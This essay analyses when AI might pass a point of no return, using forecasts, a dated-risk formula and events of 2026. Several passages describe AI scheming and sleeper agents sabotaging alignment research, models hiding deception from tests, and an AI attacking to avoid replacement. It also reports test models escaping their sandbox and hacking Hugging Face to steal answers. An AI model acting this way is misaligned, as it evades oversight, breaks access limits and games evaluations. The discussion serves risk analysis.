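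This would be the hardest of the three cases for the people affected to recognise. Trust won by manipulation can feel just like trust based on good evidence, and some of the AI's arguments might be correct. People who had avoided the AI might notice their neighbours changing, but the neighbours could dismiss them as cranks.

Davidson is more hopeful, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who use it well. That could limit the damage from addictive entertainment, where the harm shows up in individual lives. It would help much less with a decision to hand over control, because the people who made it might prosper for years.

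### What is left of the third premise

The third premise, that killing humanity is much harder than doing human work, may well be right, and RAND's obstacles and the shortage of robots could delay extinction by decades. Those decades would matter enormously to the people who lived through them, but people can't use time after the point of no return to save themselves. If AI took permanent control in 2035 and couldn't exterminate humanity until 2055, people would have had to prevent the catastrophe before 2035.

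The difficulty of killing people can still delay the loss of control when an AI would have to win a fight to take it. An AI that can't defeat people by force, or survive without them, has to hide or bargain for longer, and people may find a way to stop it in the meantime. This difficulty helps much less if people hand over control voluntarily because they trust the AI or would lose too much without it.

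To support a long final gap, the third premise would have to be that taking permanent control of humanity is much harder than doing human work. That is plausible too, since governments and armies may adopt AI slowly, and Alexander's median for the point of no return is still ten years after AGI. But it is harder to test than the original premise. RAND could count the world's warheads and estimate how much farmland they would poison, but nobody knows how to calculate how much people would have to trust or depend on AI before they could no longer change their minds.

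## Whether people would prevent it in time

The fourth premise of the sequencing argument is that people are strongly motivated to prevent their own destruction and will use the time between milestones to do so. How much that helps depends on what they can do in that time.

AI becomes existentially dangerous when its ability to do harm exceeds society's ability to detect an attack, resist it and recover from it. Both abilities can change during the gap, so the date of the last milestone can change too. Suppose AI's ability to do harm doubles every year, and society's present defences could just withstand an AI eight times as capable of harm as today's. If nobody improves the defences, the danger arrives after three doublings, which take three years. If people do improve them, the date also depends on when they start and how fast they work.

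| How often defences double | Danger arrives if people start now | Danger arrives if they start in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 years | 3 years |
| Every 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Every 15 months | 15 years | 7 years |
| Every year | Never | Never |

In the third row, starting two years late brings the danger forward by eight years. Delay does the most harm when the defences can almost keep up with the threat. Real defences vary in strength, though, and an attacker can choose the weakest point. A country with excellent protection against disease is still vulnerable if its power grid is easy to hack.

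### Defenders with the same tools

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that people could move the threshold a long way. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

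Buterin examines the biological attack that ends the scenario. A disease keeps spreading only if each infected person infects more than one other person on average. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening their immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18.

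He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 people when nobody is immune, so the claim holds near the top of his range but not near the bottom. A designed disease might also spread more easily than measles.

Buterin doesn't expect people to win a biological war cleanly, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He admits his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but he doubts that either would give an AI a sudden, complete victory.

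He is also more hopeful than most experts about defending against hacking. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have a large advantage at first, but once everyone had one, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have their own AI that is loyal to them and checks what they see online. In a short crisis, protecting only the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

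An incident in July 2026 gives this argument some support. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models without some of their usual safeguards. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". But Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion, and wrote that it did so "largely with AI of our own" (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*).

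Defenders have sometimes had a head start too. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding security flaws, and the company first released it to only about 50 organisations, then to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). An executive order signed the same day told the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate with companies and critical infrastructure operators on finding and fixing flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those operators.

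Buterin's defences work only if the leading AI does not control the local forces that provide physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

*Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong reply to Vitalik Buterin, objects that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. People would have to ask the attacker's allies to build their defences, and those AIs could refuse or supply poor ones. The reply concludes that Buterin's argument requires a world with many more independent powers than the scenario predicts.

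Buterin largely accepts this. He writes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, which is why he worries about plans for a single well-meaning company or country to win the race. His argument is much stronger if takeoff is slow. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rival six months behind has about a third as much as the leader, which may be enough to build good defences. If AI research speeds up a hundredfold, a defender six months behind an attacker could be behind by decades of ordinary progress.

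### AI that solves alignment first

People could also use the gap to make AI that doesn't want to attack them. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander thinks the dumbest AI that could solve the alignment problem might be no smarter than the best human researchers. A million such researchers working for centuries could probably solve the problem, and a company could run millions of copies of an equally able AI at high speed. If this AI arrives before any AI that could bring about the point of no return, it could solve alignment in time.

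Alexander raises two objections. The first is that alignment is partly philosophical, so it may be harder for AI than automating the economy or destroying humanity. AI companies mostly train their models on tasks that have plenty of data, clear right answers and commercial value, and much of alignment research has none of these. The second is that AIs able to sabotage alignment research unnoticed, like the sleeper agents that pessimists fear, might arrive before any AI that could solve alignment.

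He replies that companies already train AI to do machine-learning research, which should help with alignment. He adds that some alignment work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), can be tested fairly objectively, and that sabotage would be hard to hide because a misaligned AI would still need real results to align its own successor.

In the future Alexander finds most likely, AIs that do research about as well as the best humans arrive in the early 2030s and build better and better tests for deception. When developers train AI against those tests, it sometimes becomes honest and sometimes learns to hide its scheming better. Eventually the tests improve faster than the AI's ability to hide, but Alexander acknowledges that the opposite could easily happen.

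His argument probably depends too much on the number of researchers. A million copies can do centuries of thinking in a few months, but they would still have to wait for experiments. They would also need to pick ideas worth pursuing, and the best model in the TASTE test was worse than human researchers at choosing between safety proposals. By then, models could already break into companies. A dangerous skill had arrived before the judgement that safety research requires, which is the unfavourable order, though the models in July were nowhere near able to end humanity.

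Alexander's estimates suggest that safety work makes a large difference. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity, but 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. He also thinks the risk of doom would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team in a hurry. These estimates are judgements, and nobody has a way to measure the effect.

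### Why wanting to live may not be enough

AI developers want to live as much as anyone else does, but each controls only part of the risk. Suppose six companies are building advanced AI, and the chance of catastrophe is 12% if they all race and 4% if they all slow down. If one slows down while the other five keep racing, the chance is 11.5%. That company would give up its lead to reduce everyone's risk by half a percentage point. If its leaders thought they were more careful than their rivals, they might expect slowing down to increase the risk.

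Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there understand what is at stake but believe they must build the technology themselves because no one else will act responsibly. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* quotes his explanation in full. He thought many people at OpenAI, where he had worked before, hadn't fully grasped how serious the danger was.

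Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would do better by racing even if it knew that all the others would slow down. Some AI companies may be in an easier position, in which they would slow down if they could be sure that their rivals would too. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI helped to word.

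The distinction matters because reliable inspections could solve the easier problem. A company would welcome them if it only feared its rivals, but would resist if it also wanted to win. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, thinks AI companies' lobbying contradicts their public warnings. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits.

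Countries face the same problem. On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. A slowdown would also be expensive. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI.

People will try to prevent a danger only if they believe in it, and experts disagree widely about this one. As Axios reported, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, says anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says current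 systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities.

Opinion may be shifting towards caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But experts still disagree, so a government that wants to wait for a consensus still has a reason to wait.

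### Warning shots

A frightening accident could persuade people to act. Alexander defines a warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI safety as much as the September 11 attacks scared them about terrorism or COVID scared them in March 2020. He thinks there is a 50% chance of one before the point of no return.

Current AI fails in strange and uncoordinated ways, he argues, and its intelligence is rising faster than its common sense. At some point an AI might be clever enough to carry out a terrible plan but not clever enough to wait until nobody could stop it. Even a rational AI might gamble on an attack if it expected its developer to replace it soon. An AI might also attack with no hope of success, as human terrorists sometimes do.

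However, an AI can't cause a disaster on that scale until people give it control of something dangerous. Alexander expects people to hand over control slowly, starting with small systems and fixing errors before going further. A superintelligence might appear in a laboratory before then, but it would probably know not to attack early. Smaller accidents, such as a self-driving car crash, would look like ordinary bugs even if the AI had caused them deliberately.

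Many people, including Coxon, called the July break-in a "warning shot", as did Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Lawmakers behind state AI laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the year's incidents should be "a warning shot to us all". But the break-in falls well short of Alexander's definition. Congress passed a sweeping counterterrorism law about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. By contrast, more than four months after the break-in, Congress still had no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

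The incident does fit Alexander's reasons for expecting a warning. The models were capable enough to break into a company and did not wait for a better opportunity. According to OpenAI, they were fixated on getting a good test score, so they may have had no larger plan to wait for. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a future AI with long-term goals would wait.

Warnings also come mostly from AIs that are bad at hiding their bad behaviour. If developers train away the behaviour they can see, the incidents may stop because the AI has become safe or because it has learned not to get caught, and it would be hard to tell which. People might therefore relax during a few quiet years after a frightening one, when they should be most worried.

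### What the events of 2026 changed

OpenAI changed course after the break-in. It deactivated the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and tightened its controls even though this slowed its research. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had paused its own training. In September it held back another model, Astra 6.1, after it failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). But no law required any of these steps, and OpenAI could reverse them. In the week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Altman was in Washington pressing for the quick release of its latest model. Companies still can't reliably contain and monitor the models they test.

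The "Pacing the Frontier" statement was also cautious. It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but didn't ask for a slowdown to begin (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew much more public attention. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and his posts had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called AI a "catastrophic risk", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, called for a ban on superintelligence.

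A week later, the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By the end of the month, talks on a joint bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems got fixed. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026). The companies later made their promise more specific,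 but no easier to enforce. In December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Voters may push Congress further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. By early December, Congress was considering three serious bills. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and require people to stay involved in AI research.

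The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will grow about thirtyfold in those 18 months.

Governments can move faster when they want to. In June, a US government directive over a possible security problem forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, though the company said the concern didn't justify doing so (Newsday, 2026). The directive was binding, but it applied to one company's products and didn't change the race between companies. Some US states have also passed binding laws on advanced AI.

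International statements have mostly expressed concern. The Paris Call of 9 November promises independent testing, better incident reporting and ways to interrupt models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in November. In China's account, AI should stay "always under human control", and Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

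The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these declarations. Since 2 August, it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research may protect the companies. The EU adopted the law in 2024, two years before the incidents, so these powers show what earlier preparation can achieve but are weaker evidence that governments can react quickly to a new danger.

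The events of 2026 support the fourth premise's claim that people will care. Lawmakers and companies reacted within days or weeks, but general rules with penalties take a year or two to come into effect even after they are drafted. If the gap between AGI and the point of no return lasts ten years, which is Alexander's median, governments would have time to pass laws, see them fail and write better ones. But he also gives a one-in-four chance that the gap lasts less than three years, in which case a law first proposed when AGI arrived might take effect with half the gap already gone.

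### What a longer gap would bring

Governments could try to lengthen the gap, but the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out this possibility. The project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If the United States had opened talks when he wrote, in June 2026, he would have given them only a 15% chance of success. He gives the higher figure because future warning shots, growing public alarm and a US government more interested in negotiating could make a deal more likely. He thinks China has a reason to agree because it is behind and would gain time, but either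 country's leaders might not trust the inspections.

Under the agreement he has in mind, each country would monitor the other's data centres, and both would train new models at a slow, agreed rate. Researchers could test each generation thoroughly before release, watch how it behaved afterwards and look for the underlying cause of any problem. He thinks this could gain 20 to 50 years. He is less hopeful about stopping AI development completely, because better technology would eventually let small groups outside either government's control race ahead.

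AI would keep spreading during a long gap, and other companies would learn to copy it. After the July break-in, experts told Axios that models anyone can download would be able to do the same within months, and that removing their safeguards would be trivial. A developer can add new protections to a model on its own computers but can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Dario Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

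Buterin sees some of this spread as protection, because defenders need AI that is nearly as good as the attacker's. But it also increases the number of possible attackers. Suppose each group with a sufficiently dangerous model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for a major attack in any year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 1% with ten such groups and about 63% with a thousand. Wider access makes people safer only if it improves defences faster than it adds attackers. Whether it does may differ between hacking, where a developer can send a repair to every user overnight, and biology, where someone has to install the filters.

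More time also lets people become more dependent on AI. If the gap lasted 20 years because robots took a long time to build, companies and governments could spend those years handing over their work to AI. Researchers would have longer to study alignment, but people might have less power to act on the results.

Other dangers would continue during a pause. Alexander guesses that in 30 years without superintelligence, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, a 5% chance of doing so with nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of declining socially until civilisation failed. These add up to about 15%, compared with the 20% risk of doom he gives for AI. He still thinks a 30-year pause would probably be worth it, and he considers a five-year pause an easy choice.

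A badly designed pause could lose even the early benefits. If governments limited the training of new models but let companies keep buying chips, those companies could make a sudden leap when the limit ended. If only some countries took part, the others could catch up or move ahead. Inspections of data centres could help with both problems, but only if they covered stockpiled chips as well as those in use.

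## How the gaps change estimates of risk by a given date

If AI has a 20% chance of eventually destroying humanity, the chance that it does so by 2036 could be 10% or close to zero, depending on when AGI arrives and how long after that existentially dangerous superintelligence follows. Anyone with estimates of both can work out the risk by any given year.

### The formula

Start by listing every combination of AGI date and gap length that would bring the point of no return by the year in question. For each one, multiply its probability by the chance of catastrophe if it happens. The sum of these products is the dated risk:

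risk by year T = Σ P(a, g) · P(catastrophe | a, g), for all a and g with a + g ≤ T

- T is the year in question.
- a is the year when AGI arrives.
- g is the gap, in years, between AGI and the point of no return.
- P(a, g) is the probability that AGI arrives in year a and the gap lasts g years.
- P(catastrophe | a, g) is the chance of catastrophe given that date and that gap.

If AGI arrives in 2030 and the gap is ten years, that scenario adds nothing to the risk by 2036, however dangerous the AI turns out to be, but it counts in full towards the risk by 2040. Without the condition a + g ≤ T, the formula gives the eventual risk. The formula treats a catastrophe as happening at the point of no return, though the deaths may come later.

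*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a simpler calculation for the risk this century, based only on how likely superintelligence is to arrive by 2100 and how likely a catastrophe is to follow. This is reasonable when the deadline is far enough away for most gaps to have ended, but it doesn't work for a ten-year deadline because the gap could easily last longer than that.

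### A worked example

This illustration uses rounded versions of Scott Alexander's estimates in *My AI Opinions* and is not a forecast. His quartiles divide the possible AGI dates into four equally likely ranges, represented here by 2027, 2031, 2039 and 2055. Gaps of 1.5, 6, 25 and 60 years represent his four equally likely ranges of gap length. If the gap doesn't depend on the date of AGI, each of the 16 combinations has a probability of 6.25%. The table gives the date of the point of no return for each one.

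| AGI arrives | Gap of 1.5 years | Gap of 6 years | Gap of 25 years | Gap of 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | mid-2028 | 2033 | 2052 | 2087 |
| 2031 | mid-2032 | 2037 | 2056 | 2091 |
| 2039 | mid-2040 | 2045 | 2064 | 2099 |
| 2055 | mid-2056 | 2061 | 2080 | 2115 |

Three of the 16 dates fall by 2036, so the chance of reaching the point of no return by then is 18.75%. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point would want humanity gone. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 3.75%. Six of the dates fall by 2050, which makes the risk by then 7.5%.

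If there were no gap, the point of no return would come with AGI. Two of the four AGI dates fall by 2036 and three by 2050, so the risk would be 10% by 2036 and 15% by 2050. With the gaps, the risk by 2036 is less than half of that 10%. The eventual risk is 20% with or without the gaps, because all 16 combinations eventually reach the point of no return.

The example is coarse because each combination accounts for 1.25 percentage points. Moving the deadline from 2036 to 2037 therefore raises the risk from 3.75% to 5%.

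Adding Alexander's median gap to his median date for AGI would put the point of no return in 2044, with no risk by 2036 and the full 20% by 2050. The example instead gives 3.75% by 2036 and 7.5% by 2050. Only five of its 16 dates fall by 2044, and the median date is about 2056, because a long delay in either step can outweigh any time saved in the other.

Alexander's most likely single scenario isn't a good substitute either, because it puts the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s, well before the median in the example.

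### When short gaps are more dangerous

The example so far has used a 20% chance of catastrophe for every gap. But a longer gap gives people more time to build defences and solve alignment, so the chance should fall as the gap grows. Suppose it is 40% after a gap of 1.5 years, 25% after 6 years, 10% after 25 years and 5% after 60. These made-up numbers still average 20%, so the eventual risk stays the same.

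The three combinations that reach the point of no return by 2036 now have chances of 40%, 25% and 40%. Dividing each by 16 and adding the results gives a risk of about 6.6%. The same calculation for 2050 gives about 12.2%.

| Assumption | Risk by 2036 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, 20% chance of catastrophe | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Four gap lengths, 20% chance for each | 3.75% | 7.5% | 18.75% | 20% |
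| Four gap lengths, chance falls from 40% to 5% | 6.6% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 20% |

The risk by 2036 rises by three-quarters even though no date has changed. Short gaps are the most dangerous and also bring the point of no return sooner, so more of the risk comes early. The 1.5-year gaps make up a quarter of the combinations but account for half of the eventual risk.

The row with no gap probably understates the risk. If people had no time to prepare, the chance of catastrophe should be at least the 40% given for a gap of 1.5 years. At 40%, the risk by 2036 would be 20%.

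This limits how reassuring the sequencing argument can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the gap will last at least ten years and a 30% chance that there will be almost no gap. With the AGI dates in the example, the long gaps add nothing to the risk by 2036. But AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% if there is almost no gap, so the risk by 2036 is 50% × 30% × 40%, or 6%.

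The example also assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on the date of AGI, though forecasters aren't sure of this. If an earlier AGI date always came with a shorter gap, the risk by 2036 would rise from 6.6% to 10%. If it always came with a longer gap, the risk would be zero by 2036 and about 6% by 2050.

### Why delay counts in one number and not the other

A pause in AI development could lower the risk of doom by a given date more than it lowers the eventual risk. Alexander's dates and gaps assume no international pause on AI research, but he separately gives a 40% chance of a well-designed one before the point of no return. He considers cutting his overall estimate of doom from 20% to 12% to allow for this, but decides against it. This is partly because pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer, and partly because a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps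 for centuries, and delay alone doesn't reduce the overall probability of doom.

A longer gap can lower the risk by a given date without changing the eventual risk. Suppose a pause would add 30 years to the gap, the chance of a pause is 40%, and the eventual chance of catastrophe is 20%. The possibility of a pause then lowers the risk by 2036 from 3.75% to 2.25%, and the risk by 2050 from 7.5% to 4.5%. The eventual risk stays at 20% unless people use the extra years to make AI safer.

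A 60-year-old who wants to know whether AI will kill them needs an estimate of the risk by a given date. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future needs an estimate of the risk over all time, and a delay matters little to them unless it changes the outcome.

Both numbers also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Alexander's 20% covers only AIs that want to eliminate humanity. Adding his 30% chance of some other permanent harm in the remaining 80% of cases brings the total to 44%. With the dates in the example, the risk would be about 8% by 2036 and 16.5% by 2050. These figures are rough because his 30% includes a nuclear war or a biological weapon on the way to superintelligence, and either could come before the point of no return.

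Counting deaths, by contrast, lowers the estimates for early dates. If a hostile AI needed ten years after the point of no return to kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be zero by 2036 and 5% by 2050. There would still be a 3.75% chance that by 2036 it was too late to stop the AI.

### Hinton's changing deadlines

In September 2026, a BBC interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton whether there was more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He also said that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. The interviewer supplied both the 10% figure and the ten-year period.

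The deadline on Hinton's estimate of extinction risk has varied. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024). In October 2026 he gave the Guardian the same range for the coming decades, according to iFeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026). News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, which covers a visit to Vienna, repeats the range without a date.

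Someone who took all of these literally would have to believe that at least half of the eventual risk falls within the next ten years. In the worked example, less than a fifth of the risk falls in that period if the chance of catastrophe is fixed, and about a third if short gaps are more dangerous. So they would have to expect AGI sooner than Alexander does, or a shorter gap after it.

Hinton probably doesn't mean the numbers that literally. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his predictions wrong and unscientific, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

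He also told the BBC that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer. The headline of Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) presents this as a change in his estimates of extinction risk. He was more likely talking about when AI would surpass people, since the headline of Krone's *KI-Pionier*, on the Vienna visit, puts superintelligence ten years away. If superintelligence is about ten years away, extinction within ten years would require it to arrive early or to kill everyone almost as soon as it arrives.

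### What a 10% risk within ten years requires

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was more than "10% within the next decade", a period he chose himself (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He considers the risk from present models low, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as worrying about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

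His estimate is therefore the probability that AI improves itself into a superintelligence, passes the point of no return and kills everyone, all by about 2036. Very different views about how likely that timing is and how likely the AI is to be hostile can produce the same 10%.

| Chance that the point of no return comes early enough | Chance of extinction needed if it does |
|---|---|
| 18.75%, as in the worked example | 53% |
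| 30% | 33% |
| 50%, as in the example with no gap | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

Hubinger must either expect faster progress than Alexander does or think hostile AI is much more likely. Both may be true, since he also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave an even higher estimate, a one in three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. On the dates in the worked example, the risk by 2036 couldn't exceed 18.75% even if every AI past the point of no return were hostile, so Turner must expect a much quicker sequence. He said that the outcome depended on what people did next, and that he was describing what would happen if they kept creating AI in the same way, so his estimate may not allow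 for a change of course.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to International Business Times. He also told the Wall Street Journal that in aggressive scenarios things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027. If those scenarios are right, people might have about a year left to act before losing control, even though most would still be alive in 2029.

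Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's estimate, Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty do not all refer to the same claim, although the same article says they do. Amodei's range is for a catastrophe to civilisation, which could leave survivors, and the article gives no date for it. Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies only if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so he could still put the risk by 2036 quite low if he thought nobody would build it by then.

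### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He doesn't say when the deaths would happen. He writes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, which is closer to a date for the point of no return than for the deaths themselves.

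Irving's 50% is about five times Hubinger's estimate, but it is an eventual risk, while Hubinger's is the risk by a set date. With the timing in the worked example, an eventual risk of 50% would mean a 9% risk of passing the point of no return with a hostile AI by 2036. Irving seems to expect the outcome to be settled sooner than the example assumes, so his own figure for 2036 would probably be higher.

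Irving says he isn't claiming precision. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, which cites the Express, he used to say the risk was between 10% and 90% and he couldn't narrow it down. He then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. He doesn't expect the chance to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before people have either survived or not.

Putting his whole range into the worked example gives a risk of 2% to 17% by 2036, and 4% to 34% by 2050. The range is wide because anyone working on the question knows so little. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from this lack of knowledge and that probability isn't always the best way to express it.

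CSET uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. Techniques that keep these two numbers separate call them "belief" and "plausibility". A government that saw only a number in between wouldn't know whether its experts had good evidence for that number or none, and it would still have to decide whether to prepare for the low end or the high end.

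### Sceptics who expect a gap of centuries

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied why people disagree so much about these numbers. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave an average chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38% (80,000 Hours, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 2024).

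The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

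Neither group's estimates changed much. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Of six concerned participants who became less worried, three said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

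Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. They also largely agreed that AI would become powerful, which the study defined as exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such AI by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

The two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. The study asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

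So the sceptics accepted something like the sequencing argument, with a gap of centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main disagreements: how long AI will take to get far beyond people in every relevant domain, how often AI will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will still be difficult for advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Three of these are close to premises of the argument. Some sceptics added that AI would need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The researchers don't fully explain why the sceptics expected such a long gap, and they list this as a question for further work.

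The question about displacement is an imperfect measure of danger, because some participants might have welcomed the change. In a comment, Ryan Greenblatt asked whether people who chose to follow the advice of AIs that truly represented their interests would count as displaced.

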